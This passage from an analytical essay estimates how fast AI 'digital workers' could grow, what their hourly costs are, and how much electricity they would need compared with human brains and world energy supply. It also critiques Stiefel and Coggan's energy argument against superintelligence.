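Ord's December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines what such work costs. It uses a METR chart showing the length of task each model can complete half the time at a given budget, where length is the time a person would need. Dividing the budget by this length gives a cost per hour of human work. At their most economical, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply near the longest tasks each model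 could complete. GPT-5's rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 an hour.

Models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He warns that the chart covers few models and that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models.

METR's records of individual runs show much lower costs. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29. Ord's figures are higher because he divides the budget a model needs for its longest and most expensive successes by the length of a more typical task. In METR's records, when leading models succeed at tasks near the limit of their abilities, they cost about 3% of what a person would, and that share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. The low cost is partly a selection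 effect, since models probably succeed most often on tasks that happen to be cheap. The trend may also be hard to follow from here, as METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

Even the run records don't support 25-fold annual growth in the number of the most capable AI workers. They suggest that the cost of an hour of these workers' labour stays a steady share of an engineer's wage, rather than falling tenfold each year. If so, their number can grow only as fast as spending on them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on computing is growing three- to fourfold a year.

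Li and Bye's forecast also suggests slower growth at the frontier. Running leading models, the chips in their estimate could match at most 700 million full-time employees by the end of 2027. Digital workers already matched about 140 million in early 2026, so growth over two years would be at most fivefold, or 2.2 times a year. If the chips ran the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could match 8 billion employees, and the rate would be 7.6 times a year. These comparisons are rough because an hour of running time in 2027 may produce much more than an hour did in 2025.

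MacAskill and Moorhouse answer part of this by arguing that a company that could run ten times as many copies of last year's model would presumably run fewer copies of a better one only if the better model were worth more. On this view, AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, even if the number of copies grows more slowly. The argument works if the extra copies would have been useful. If the older model couldn't do a job at all, running ten times as many copies of it would have added no labour for that job.

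### When AI could pass the human workforce

With a starting count and a constant growth rate, the time to parity is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln(\text{target} \div \text{start})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth})}$$

The table's target is the workforce of 3.5 billion. Its two starting points are the estimate of 100 million digital workers at the beginning of 2026 and the low end of the interval, which is 5.5 million before rounding.

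| Yearly growth | Years from 100 million | Years from 5.5 million | What could produce this growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 3.0 | 5.4 | Chips alone, at their average rate since 2022 |
| 5 times | 2.2 | 4.0 | The conservative case |
| 10 times | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 times the hardware and a fourfold fall in cost |
| 25 times | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 times the hardware and a tenfold fall in cost |

The dates run from early 2027 to the middle of 2031. If hardware kept growing 2.6 times a year, as it did over the past year, parity would take 3.7 or 6.8 years. The high end of the interval, 4 billion, is already above the target.

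The faster the number of AI workers grows, the less the date of parity depends on how many there are at the start or how much human labour they have to match. Starting with one-eighteenth as many workers delays parity by 2.4 years at the slowest rate in the table and by 0.9 years at the fastest. Matching the thinking that all 8.3 billion people do in their waking hours takes nearly five times as much AI labour as matching the workforce, but it adds only 1.3 years at the slowest rate and half a year at the fastest. At 24% a year, by contrast, going from 100 million AI workers to 3.5 billion would take more than 16 years.

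These calculations assume that a growth rate holds, which is not certain for any of the rates. Hardware could grow more slowly if data centres cannot get enough electricity. The starting count also measures capacity rather than work done.

The faster rates also apply only if the AI workers' ability stays the same, because costs fall tenfold a year only for a fixed level of ability. The starting count is based on GPT-5, so if the number grew 25-fold a year, the 3.5 billion AI workers of early 2027 could do only the tasks GPT-5 could do in 2025. The number of AI workers that keep up with the best models would grow more slowly, probably at a rate closer to the one in the top row.

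MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise treat growth and ability as separate questions. They think AI systems will probably be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires by 2045, and possibly within a few years of 2025. If that ability came late, there might already be enough chips to use it widely. Growth of 3.3 times a year would turn 100 million AI workers into 12 billion by the start of 2030, if the more capable systems cost no more to run.

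## How much energy an hour of AI work takes

The electricity supply limits how fast the number of AI workers can grow, so the energy each one needs matters as much as the supply of chips. The median estimate is that AI uses about 290 watt-hours to do an hour of human work, but the plausible range is 7 to 5,000 watt-hours. Most of this uncertainty is about how many AI workers a chip can support, since the electricity needed to run a chip is much better known.

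### From the grid to the chip

Most of the electricity that enters an AI data centre does not reach an AI chip. Epoch AI used mainly the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 servers to work out where the electricity goes when a site runs at full load. The table shows how 100 watts from the grid are divided.

| Stage | Watts remaining | What uses the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 100 | |
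| Computing equipment | 71 | Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion |
| Servers | 63 | Switches between servers and the computers that manage them |
| AI chips | 41 | Ordinary processors, storage and connections inside the server |

The site therefore needs 2.44 watts for every watt its AI chips draw. The first step is the least certain because it depends heavily on cooling, and some types of chiller are twice as efficient as others.

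Much of the electricity that reaches the chips doesn't go into arithmetic either. According to *Networking-Aware Energy Efficiency in Agentic AI Inference* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, fetching and moving data takes a lot of energy and often limits efficiency more than calculation does. Agents also leave chips idle while they use other software. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured this on a machine with Nvidia's Blackwell hardware, using 50 programming tasks. The AI hardware drew about 800 watts while the model was generating text and about 150 watts while the agent ran commands and tests. This other work kept the ordinary processor busy, so the whole machine averaged 1,406 watts. Measuring only the AI hardware would have missed about 44% of the energy.

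### Ten gigawatts or thirty

Published totals for the power of the world's AI chips around the end of 2025 differ by a factor of three, largely because the smaller one covers only the chips. Epoch AI put more than 15 million H100-equivalents at over 10 gigawatts, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 29.6 gigawatts for 17.1 million, nearly as much as New York State uses at its peak. Stanford HAI multiplies 11.8 gigawatts for the chips alone by about 2.5, as Epoch AI does, to cover servers, cooling and everything else. Its figures work out to 0.69 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the chip and 1.7 kilowatts for the whole facility.

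These figures assume that every chip draws its rated power. Mytton stresses in *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?* that this rating is a maximum, so actual use was probably lower. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie discusses an IEA estimate that AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is an average of 17.7 gigawatts. Over the same year, the rated power of all the chips sold, including overheads, rose from 13.5 to 29.6 gigawatts and averaged about 22. The data centres therefore drew about 80% of the rated power, or 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

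This comparison is rough, partly because it includes chips that had not yet been installed. If installation takes three months, the chips already running must have drawn nearly their full rated power, and the figure returns to 1.7 kilowatts.

Other evidence supports a central figure of 1.4 kilowatts per H100. The chip is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and its network. Adding 10% for cooling and power conversion gives 1.4 kilowatts. The newest large sites hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of computing equipment. Even with the 40% facility overhead that Epoch AI assumes at peak load, that is 1.3 kilowatts each. The true average is unlikely to be more than about a quarter above 1.4 kilowatts.

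### Watts per digital worker

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates OpenAI's inference capacity at 480,000 H100-equivalents. At 1.4 kilowatts each, these would draw about 670 megawatts. The table divides this power by Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of digital workers and by each end of its 90% interval.

| Digital workers | Power per worker, averaged over 24 hours | Energy per eight-hour day's work | Energy per hour of work |
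|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 1,700 watts | 40 kilowatt-hours | 5 kilowatt-hours |
| 7 million | 96 watts | 2.3 kilowatt-hours | 290 watt-hours |
| 300 million | 2.2 watts | 54 watt-hours | 7 watt-hours |

The 96 watts is an average over 24 hours, in which a digital worker does eight hours of human work. A system that does an hour of human work every hour draws three times as much, about 290 watts.

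The energy per token provides a check. If the same chips generate 19 trillion tokens a day, each token takes about 3 joules, or 0.00085 watt-hours. *Photons = Tokens* uses a reasonably close figure of 0.0005 watt-hours. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour a person would need. At 0.00085 watt-hours per token, AI would use 85 to 850 watt-hours to do an hour of human work.

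The coding agent on the Blackwell machine used far more power, at 1,406 watts. The machine's AI hardware was often idle while the agent ran tests. A commercial operator can use those gaps to serve other customers, which is one reason laboratory measurements tend to overstate the energy a large service uses.

The estimate of 96 watts also excludes the electricity used to develop the model. OpenAI's whole stock of chips at the time, 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, or 220 watts per digital worker. The 220-watt figure is the right one for estimating how much electricity an AI company needs in total, while the 96-watt figure is better for estimating how much is needed to run one more copy of a finished model.

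Electricity is a small part of the price of AI labour. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites data showing that American electricity has cost roughly 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2000, adjusted for inflation. At that price, 290 watt-hours costs about 5 cents, while Epoch AI put the price of GPT-5's tokens for an hour of human work at $1 to $10. AI companies could therefore pay much more for electricity without having to raise their prices much, provided they can get it.

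### Comparisons with people

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Averaged over the whole day, a digital worker uses 96 watts, about five times as much. During working hours, the AI system draws 290 watts, about 14 times the brain's 20. This comparison shows how efficiently chips and brains turn energy into finished work. It is a poor guide to the cost of employing either, since a brain can't work without a body.

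Sharma finds a much larger gap. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s on 20 watts does 50 to 5,000 times as many operations per joule as Sharma assumes for AI hardware. The gap is smaller for digital workers because language models need far fewer operations than a brain to produce the same text. An AI system that needed 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s to do a person's work would draw about 6 kilowatts, based on the useful operations per joule implied by Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI.

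An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts, almost exactly as much as the median digital worker. The body's energy use is the better comparison for how much energy it takes to keep a worker going. But people eat whether or not they have a job, so giving their work to AI doesn't save that energy. The comparison also leaves out the energy used to grow and deliver the food, and any fuel burned to generate the electricity.

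Primary energy use per person is the most useful figure for judging how a larger workforce would affect the world's energy supply. Sharma puts the world's primary energy use at about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, or 2,400 watts for each of 8.3 billion people. This covers homes, transport, factories and farms as well as work. If a gas-fired power station turns half its fuel into electricity, a digital worker's 96 watts of electricity takes about 190 watts of gas, which is 8% of what the average person uses. On the median estimate, adding a digital worker therefore takes much less energy than adding a person to the population.

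All three comparisons depend on the number of digital workers. At the low count, a digital worker uses more than 80 times as much power as a brain, and generating that power from gas takes more energy than an average person uses in total. At the high count, a digital worker uses about a ninth as much power as a brain, so AI would already be more energy-efficient than people at the tasks it can do.

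### Energy per query

Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini models, and Sam Altman gave about 0.34 for the average ChatGPT query. Ritchie gives little weight to Altman's number because OpenAI published no method for it. Independent estimates are similar. Microsoft Research's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives a median estimate of 0.31 watt-hours per query for leading models in large commercial services, with half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. Ostrovsky gives 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, but that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

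Some published estimates are far higher. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by Jegham and colleagues that GPT-5, when set to reason at length, uses about 22 watt-hours for a prompt and an answer of roughly 1,000 tokens each. Hidden reasoning probably accounts for part of the difference. The Microsoft study also found that prominent estimates overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times when they don't reflect how commercial services run. If the GPT-5 estimate were overstated by that much, the true figure would be about 1 to 5 watt-hours.

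*TokWatt* (2026), an open database of such estimates, shows how widely energy use varies between tasks:

| Task | Watt-hours | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One generated image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Longer chat answer | 2.3 | 0.97–3.2 |
| One task given to an AI agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 | 41–1,200 |
| One developer's use of coding agents in a day | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

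The database contains 33 estimates for short answers but at most three for any of the agent tasks, so the figures that matter most for AI labour have the least evidence. The figure for a developer's daily use of agents, 2.15 kilowatt-hours, is close to the 2.3 kilowatt-hours calculated for a digital worker's day. Ritchie reaches 2.4 kilowatt-hours by assuming that a heavy user gives agents 24 tasks a day at 100 watt-hours each, and compares the total to one cycle of a tumble dryer.

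This agreement suggests that the median estimate for a digital worker is about right, without confirming it. The developer figures measure the electricity one person's agents use, and those agents might do half a day's human work or several days' worth. Failed attempts also add to the energy each success takes. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes a proposal by Panigrahy and Tyagi to divide the energy of all attempts by the number of goals achieved. An agent can still save energy by calling an ordinary program instead of writing a long answer.

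Tokens differ in how much energy they take. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that 94.8% of coding agents' tokens were stored text that the model was reading again. Reading stored text takes less calculation than reading new text, but the chips still have to fetch it from memory and relate each new token to it. An energy estimate based on token counts can therefore be badly wrong if it treats all tokens alike or assumes that stored ones take no energy.

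Chatbot queries account for very little of AI's electricity use. Ritchie describes a calculation in the IEA's report that assumes 10 billion queries a day, about four times what ChatGPT reported, at a generous 1 watt-hour each. Those queries would use 3.65 terawatt-hours a year, about 2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The final training runs of individual models don't explain the rest, since Grok 4's reportedly took only 0.31 terawatt-hours. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI built into other services, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation. Companies don't publish a breakdown, so nobody outside them knows how much of the electricity goes to the kind of work a digital worker does.

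### Falling energy per task, heavier tasks

The IEA finds that the energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Better chips explain only a small part of this. According to Stanford HAI, leading chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as they did a decade ago, an improvement of roughly 26% a year. Most of the fall must have come from software, including smaller models with the same abilities and better ways of serving many users at once.

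The IEA also reports that video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. *TokWatt* reports that a coding session uses about 940 times as much as a short chat answer. A user who switches from asking questions to running a coding agent therefore cancels out about three years of efficiency gains, even if efficiency improves tenfold each year. As a result, total electricity use has kept rising, and in AI-focused data centres it grew by 50% in 2025.

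Like the fall in price, the tenfold fall in energy applies only to tasks that AI could already do. A digital worker with GPT-5's abilities might need 10 watts after a year and 1 watt after two, but one that keeps up with the best models may still need around 100. The energy for an hour of frontier work will hardly fall if the cost of that work stays a steady share of an engineer's wage, as METR's records suggest, and electricity stays a steady share of that cost.

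### Operations per joule

Compute efficiency measures hardware separately from software. Sharma assumes 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule for AI in 2026, well below the peak ratings of the newest chips because real systems lose energy to cooling, moving data and sitting idle. Sharma describes this as about a tenth of what Nvidia's B200 can reach with 16-bit numbers, but the paper's table lists the B200 at 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which is only four times as much.

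The figures for OpenAI suggest that even Sharma's assumption is too high for language models. An H100's peak of 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at 700 watts is about 2.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule, or 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> if we count the 1.4 kilowatts the whole facility draws per chip. But Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's inference chips did only 10<sup>25</sup> useful FLOP a day, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> per joule, a sixth of Sharma's figure. Sharma's figure is therefore closer to a facility's peak efficiency than to its efficiency in use, and forecasts that use it for language models should still allow for low utilisation.

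Engineers can raise compute efficiency by storing numbers in fewer bits. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers needs roughly a quarter as many parts as one for 16-bit numbers, and each number takes half as much energy to move. Sharma finds that in practice, each halving of the number of bits makes chips two to four times as efficient. Few halvings remain, because developers already use 4-bit numbers for some inference.

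Faster memory also helps by reducing the time chips spend waiting. Nvidia's Rubin chip has no more peak operations per joule than the B200, since it uses around 2 kilowatts compared with about 1. But it can move 22 terabytes per second to and from memory, compared with 8 for the B200, which is 20% to 50% more per watt. This can raise the number of tokens per joule even if peak operations per joule stay the same.

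### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum for the energy that some steps in a computation take. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves it at 0 whatever it was before. The bit then has fewer possible states, so by the laws of thermodynamics disorder must increase somewhere else, and the computer gives off heat. The minimum energy per erased bit is the Landauer limit:

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

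Here *k<sub>B</sub>* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, about the temperature of a warm room, the minimum energy to erase one bit is about 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits.

That is 350 million times Sharma's 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule, but the two figures have different units. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 one-bit multiplications, and the circuit must then add up the results. Many of these steps turn two bits into one and so lose information. If each FLOP erased a thousand bits, the limit would be 3.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per joule, which is still 350,000 times Sharma's figure and about 2 million times the useful rate at OpenAI.

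Present chips are so far from the Landauer limit because they hold each bit at a voltage high enough to keep random heat from flipping it, and because they use a lot of energy sending signals along wires. If chips kept becoming ten times more efficient each decade, they would close a 350,000-fold gap in about 55 years. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less energy than the limit. Over the next decade, the energy an AI worker needs will depend on software, memory and chip design rather than on the Landauer limit.

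## The power an AI workforce as large as humanity's would need

A workforce of 3.5 billion digital workers, one for every working person, would need about 340 gigawatts at the median estimate of 96 watts each, or roughly 9% of the world's electricity. The estimates vary so widely that AI data centres already draw more than enough power for this workforce at the low end, while the world doesn't generate enough electricity for it at the high end. If each AI worker needed as much computing power as some estimates give for a human brain, matching the whole population would take many times more energy than humanity now uses in total.

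### How much energy the world uses

World electricity demand was 31,779 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 3.6 terawatts, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), which cites the think tank Ember. Solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours, an average of 317 gigawatts, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). The median AI workforce would use slightly more than that, at 340 gigawatts. World demand grew by 849 terawatt-hours during the year, an average of 97 gigawatts, so 340 gigawatts is about three and a half years of growth at that pace.

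Electricity is only part of the energy people use. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's primary energy use in 2025 at 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), an average of 19 terawatts. That is about 2,300 watts per person. The average is about 850 watts per person in India and 8,600 in the United States.

Power stations that burn fuel lose much of its energy as heat, so the two totals can't be compared directly. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, estimates that each unit of electricity delivered in 2025 took 2.3 units of primary energy. On that basis, the median AI workforce's 340 gigawatts of electricity would take about 780 gigawatts of primary energy, or 4% of the world's supply. All data centres together averaged 55 gigawatts of electricity in 2025,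 a sixth of what that workforce would need.

### The totals

Each total in the table is the power per worker multiplied by the number of people in the human group. The rows for digital workers use the figures derived from Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's capacity. The rows for brain-equivalents assume 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule, as Sharma does.

| AI workforce | Power per worker | Total power | Compared with world electricity | Total after a tenfold efficiency gain |
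|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million digital workers, median | 96 watts | 1 gigawatt | 0.03% | 0.1 gigawatts |
| 3.5 billion digital workers, low | 2.2 watts | 8 gigawatts | 0.2% | 0.8 gigawatts |
| 3.5 billion digital workers, median | 96 watts | 340 gigawatts | 9% | 34 gigawatts |
| 3.5 billion digital workers, high | 1,700 watts | 6 terawatts | 1.6 times | 600 gigawatts |
| 8.3 billion brain-equivalents at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 1 kilowatt | 8 terawatts | 2.3 times | 0.8 terawatts |
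| 8.3 billion brain-equivalents at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s | 10 kilowatts | 80 terawatts | 23 times | 8 terawatts |
| 8.3 billion brain-equivalents at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 100 kilowatts | 800 terawatts | 230 times | 80 terawatts |

An AI workforce that matched the world's researchers would need about as much power as one very large data centre site. Matching the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers would take 96 gigawatts, less than twice what all data centres drew in 2025. Matching the thinking that all 8.3 billion people do in 16 waking hours would require two digital workers per person, which would take 1.6 terawatts, or 44% of the world's electricity.

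Including the electricity used to develop new models would raise the workforce's total from 340 to 770 gigawatts, about a fifth of the world's electricity.

The brain-equivalent totals are much larger partly because a brain-equivalent runs day and night, while a digital worker works eight hours a day. Matching the workforce's 40-hour weeks would take only 830 million brain-equivalents, which at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each would need 0.8 terawatts instead of 8. Digital workers also work at weekends, so 2.5 billion of them could cover the same hours with 240 gigawatts. For equal hours, the power gap between the median digital worker and the lowest brain estimate shrinks from 25-fold to about 3.5-fold.

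But OpenAI's chips did only about a sixth as many useful operations per joule as Sharma assumes. At that efficiency, the 830 million brain-equivalents would need 5 terawatts, and the power in every brain-equivalent row of the table would be about six times as high.

An independent figure for power per worker gives a total about twice the median. 01.me assumes that an AI worker draws about 650 watts while running, including facility overhead, so 10 gigawatts would support about 15 million of them. The 830 million such systems needed to cover the workforce's hours would draw 540 gigawatts, compared with 240 for digital workers. This difference is small given how differently a worker is defined in the two estimates.

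### Why the totals differ so much

Nearly all of the spread in these totals comes from the computing power assumed per worker. The high total for 3.5 billion digital workers is about 750 times the low one, and the highest brain total is a hundred times the lowest.

The other inputs matter far less. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Using that figure instead of 1.4 kilowatts would lower the median total from 340 gigawatts to about 270. Counting everyone alive instead of only the workforce, and waking hours instead of working hours, would raise the total less than fivefold.

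A tenfold gain in efficiency would make the most difference to the middle rows. The high estimate for digital workers would drop from more than all the world's electricity to 17% of it, and the lowest brain estimate would drop to 23%. The low estimate for digital workers is within the world's electricity supply without any gain, while 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s per brain would still require 23 times that supply after a tenfold gain.

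How soon such a gain might come depends on its source. Gurses calculates that the energy per logic operation has fallen by a factor of about 500 billion since 1950, an average of tenfold every six and a half years. Leading AI chips have recently taken about a decade to improve tenfold. At that recent pace, a need for 80 terawatts would fall to today's electricity supply in 14 years, and a need for 800 terawatts would do so in 24.

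Software can improve much faster, but it reduces the power needed by digital workers only, not by brain-equivalents. If a program does the same job with a tenth of the operations, a digital worker needs a tenth of the power. After one such gain, 3.5 billion digital workers with GPT-5's abilities would need 34 gigawatts, less than data centres already use. Workers that keep up with the newest models might still need close to 340 gigawatts.

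### The energy budget of a civilisation

Sharma instead asks how much thinking a given supply of energy could support. The calculation builds on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use. Kardashev defined Type I as a civilisation using about as much power as humanity did at the time, 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> watts. Gurses traces how later writers redefined it as a civilisation that uses as much power as its planet receives from its star. Sharma uses the astronomer Carl Sagan's value for Type I, 10<sup>16</sup> watts, which is about 500 times the world's present primary energy use.

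Sharma's formula is

$$\text{brain-equivalents} = \frac{\text{power} \times \text{share used for AI} \times \text{FLOP per joule}}{\text{FLOP/s per brain}}$$

Sharma takes current world primary energy use as 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. If all of it went to AI at 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule, it would support 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s per brain, that is 2 billion brain-equivalents, or about one for every four people. Across the range of brain estimates, the result runs from 200 million to 20 billion. If AI got 1% of the energy, the central estimate would be 20 million. All data centres together used only about 0.24% of primary energy in 2024.

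The figure of 2 billion is probably too high, because the formula combines primary energy with operations per joule of electricity. With Gurses's conversion factor of 2.3, the same primary energy would supply about 8.7 terawatts of electricity, enough for about 870 million brain-equivalents. The correction would be smaller if more of the electricity came from solar panels and wind turbines, because they burn no fuel and energy statistics include only the electricity they produce.

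A Type I civilisation that used 1% of its 10<sup>16</sup> watts for AI could run 10 billion brain-equivalents, one for each person in Sharma's assumed population. At 10%, it could run ten per person. Sharma puts the combined uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude, so these results could be 30 to 100 times too high or too low.

With more efficient chips, today's energy supply could power one brain-equivalent per person. Sharma considers three levels of efficiency for 2035. At 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, ten times the 2026 figure, one brain-equivalent per person would take half of the world's primary energy. At 10<sup>14</sup> it would take 5%, and at 10<sup>15</sup> only 0.5%. The recent trend in chips leads roughly to the first level, and the other two require much faster progress. Sharma concludes that energy will limit the supply of machine thinking if efficiency stalls. If efficiency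 keeps improving, Sharma expects the limits to be the share of energy that societies choose to devote to AI and who gets access to the results.

Sharma's results look very different when measured in digital workers. The electricity the world already generates could run 38 billion digital workers at 96 watts each, more than four per person. A civilisation needs planetary amounts of energy only if its AI has to match the brain's operations as well as its work.

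For a Type II civilisation, which uses all the power of its star, Sharma's table gives 38 billion brain-equivalents per person at a 1% share. Sharma calls everything beyond Type I a thought experiment.

### The argument that AI would need too much power

The strongest case on energy grounds against a superhuman supply of AI labour is in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023). Stiefel and Coggan define a superintelligence as a man-made computing system significantly more intelligent than humans. They argue that it would have to outperform whole populations, because human achievements come from groups rather than single brains, and that it would have to do so on hardware far less energy-efficient than brains. They conclude that it would need much more power than any industrial country has.

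Their "Erasi equation" (short for Energy Requirement for Artificial Superintelligence) multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{power needed} = \text{power per brain} \times \text{efficiency gap} \times \text{group size} \times \text{superiority}$$

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Power per brain | 12 watts | An estimate of the brain's energy use |
| Efficiency gap | 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> | A computer simulation of mouse brain tissue |
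| Group size | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | The world's population in 2022 |
| Superiority | 3 | The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's |

The result is 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. In Stiefel and Coggan's more optimistic case, the machine has to surpass only one person. That takes 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, about 50 times the world's primary energy use and 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

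The power estimate depends almost entirely on the efficiency gap. Stiefel and Coggan derive it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has 10,000 times as many, so they scale this up to 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real tissue, so they multiply by that factor to get the power needed to run it at the brain's speed.

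The paper uses an efficiency gap of 9 × 10<sup>8</sup> before the correction for speed, but dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10<sup>8</sup>. Fixing this error divides both results by four. The optimistic case falls to 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, still over ten times the world's primary energy use, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the error.

### Simulating a brain and doing its work

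The larger problem is that the equation is for simulating brain tissue, which AI systems don't do. To simulate one person's brain in real time, the Blue Brain method would need about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP/s, some 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Most of this computing would go into modelling the behaviour of cells and molecules. Simulating a pocket calculator's circuits in detail would likewise take far more computing than doing the calculator's sums.

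Language models can do some kinds of work with far less computing than a brain simulation needs. Simulating a human brain at full speed for one hour would use about 81 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than half of what all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. On tasks it can do, GPT-5 uses about 290 watt-hours to do the work a human does in an hour. Even if it used 5 kilowatt-hours, the high estimate, the simulation would use about 16 billion times as much.

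Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this reply. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do as much computation as the brain. In their view, highly simplified neurons won't be enough, and the Blue Brain figures are a lower bound because the simulation omits many of the ways cells process information. They don't accept success in limited areas, such as chess or writing text, as evidence of human-level intelligence. They concede that a design without biological detail might be a thousand times more efficient, but say this would reduce the problem without solving it.

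By the paper's figures, however, a thousandfold gain would be enough for the optimistic case. It would cut the power needed to 970 gigawatts, or 240 with the slip corrected, both below the 1.2 terawatts of American generating capacity that the paper uses for comparison. A superintelligence that had to surpass all 8 billion people would still need hundreds of millions of times the world's primary energy, or about a quarter of that with the slip corrected.

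The claim that equal intelligence takes equal computation is harder to test, because it depends on what counts as intelligence. But labour can be counted without settling that. If a model fixes a fault in a program, the customer has the repaired program, however few operations the model used and whether or not it understood anything. So the claim could be true of intelligence without limiting the supply of work that models can already do.

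The right group size also depends on whether the estimate is about intelligence or labour. A superintelligence might surpass humanity without matching the sum of its brains, since most people spend most of their time on things other than hard problems, and groups lose a lot of effort to coordination. An estimate of the power needed to supply as much intellectual labour as everyone alive should use 8 billion people, although people don't work around the clock. It should also use a superiority factor of 1 rather than 3, since AI would only have to match the amount of human labour.

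### Whether physics sets the limit

Stiefel and Coggan attribute the obstacle to "the basic thermodynamics of computation", but their numbers are for particular chips running a particular program. In a preprint, they called the energy requirement a "hard limit" that "will prevent" superintelligence. In the published paper, they call superintelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current computer designs, but possible in principle. This later claim is easier to defend because limits on the scale of Landauer's are, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts it, "far beyond current hardware".

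Researchers disagree about whether the brain is close to the physical limit on energy efficiency. If it is, chips could never become much more efficient than brains at the same operations. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell has argued that it is close to the limit, partly because a synapse does something like a multiplication, which takes far more energy than flipping a simple switch, and partly because most of the energy in any computer goes into moving signals. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects Cannell's analysis. The dispute matters for the distant future of chips, but not for whether AI could match the human workforce, because the 290 watts that AI systems use while working is already low enough, even though they are less efficient than brains.

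### What survives of the objection

The equation still gives a large power requirement when its inputs come from working AI systems. An AI system working at a human pace draws 290 watts, about 24 times the 12 watts the paper gives for a brain. Replacing 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> with 24, and keeping 8 billion people and a superiority of 3, gives about 7 terawatts. This is roughly a trillion times less than the published result, but twice the world's electricity and nearly six times American generating capacity. So Stiefel and Coggan are right that, unless AI becomes more efficient, outdoing all of humanity several times over, day and night, would take more power than industrial countries now have.

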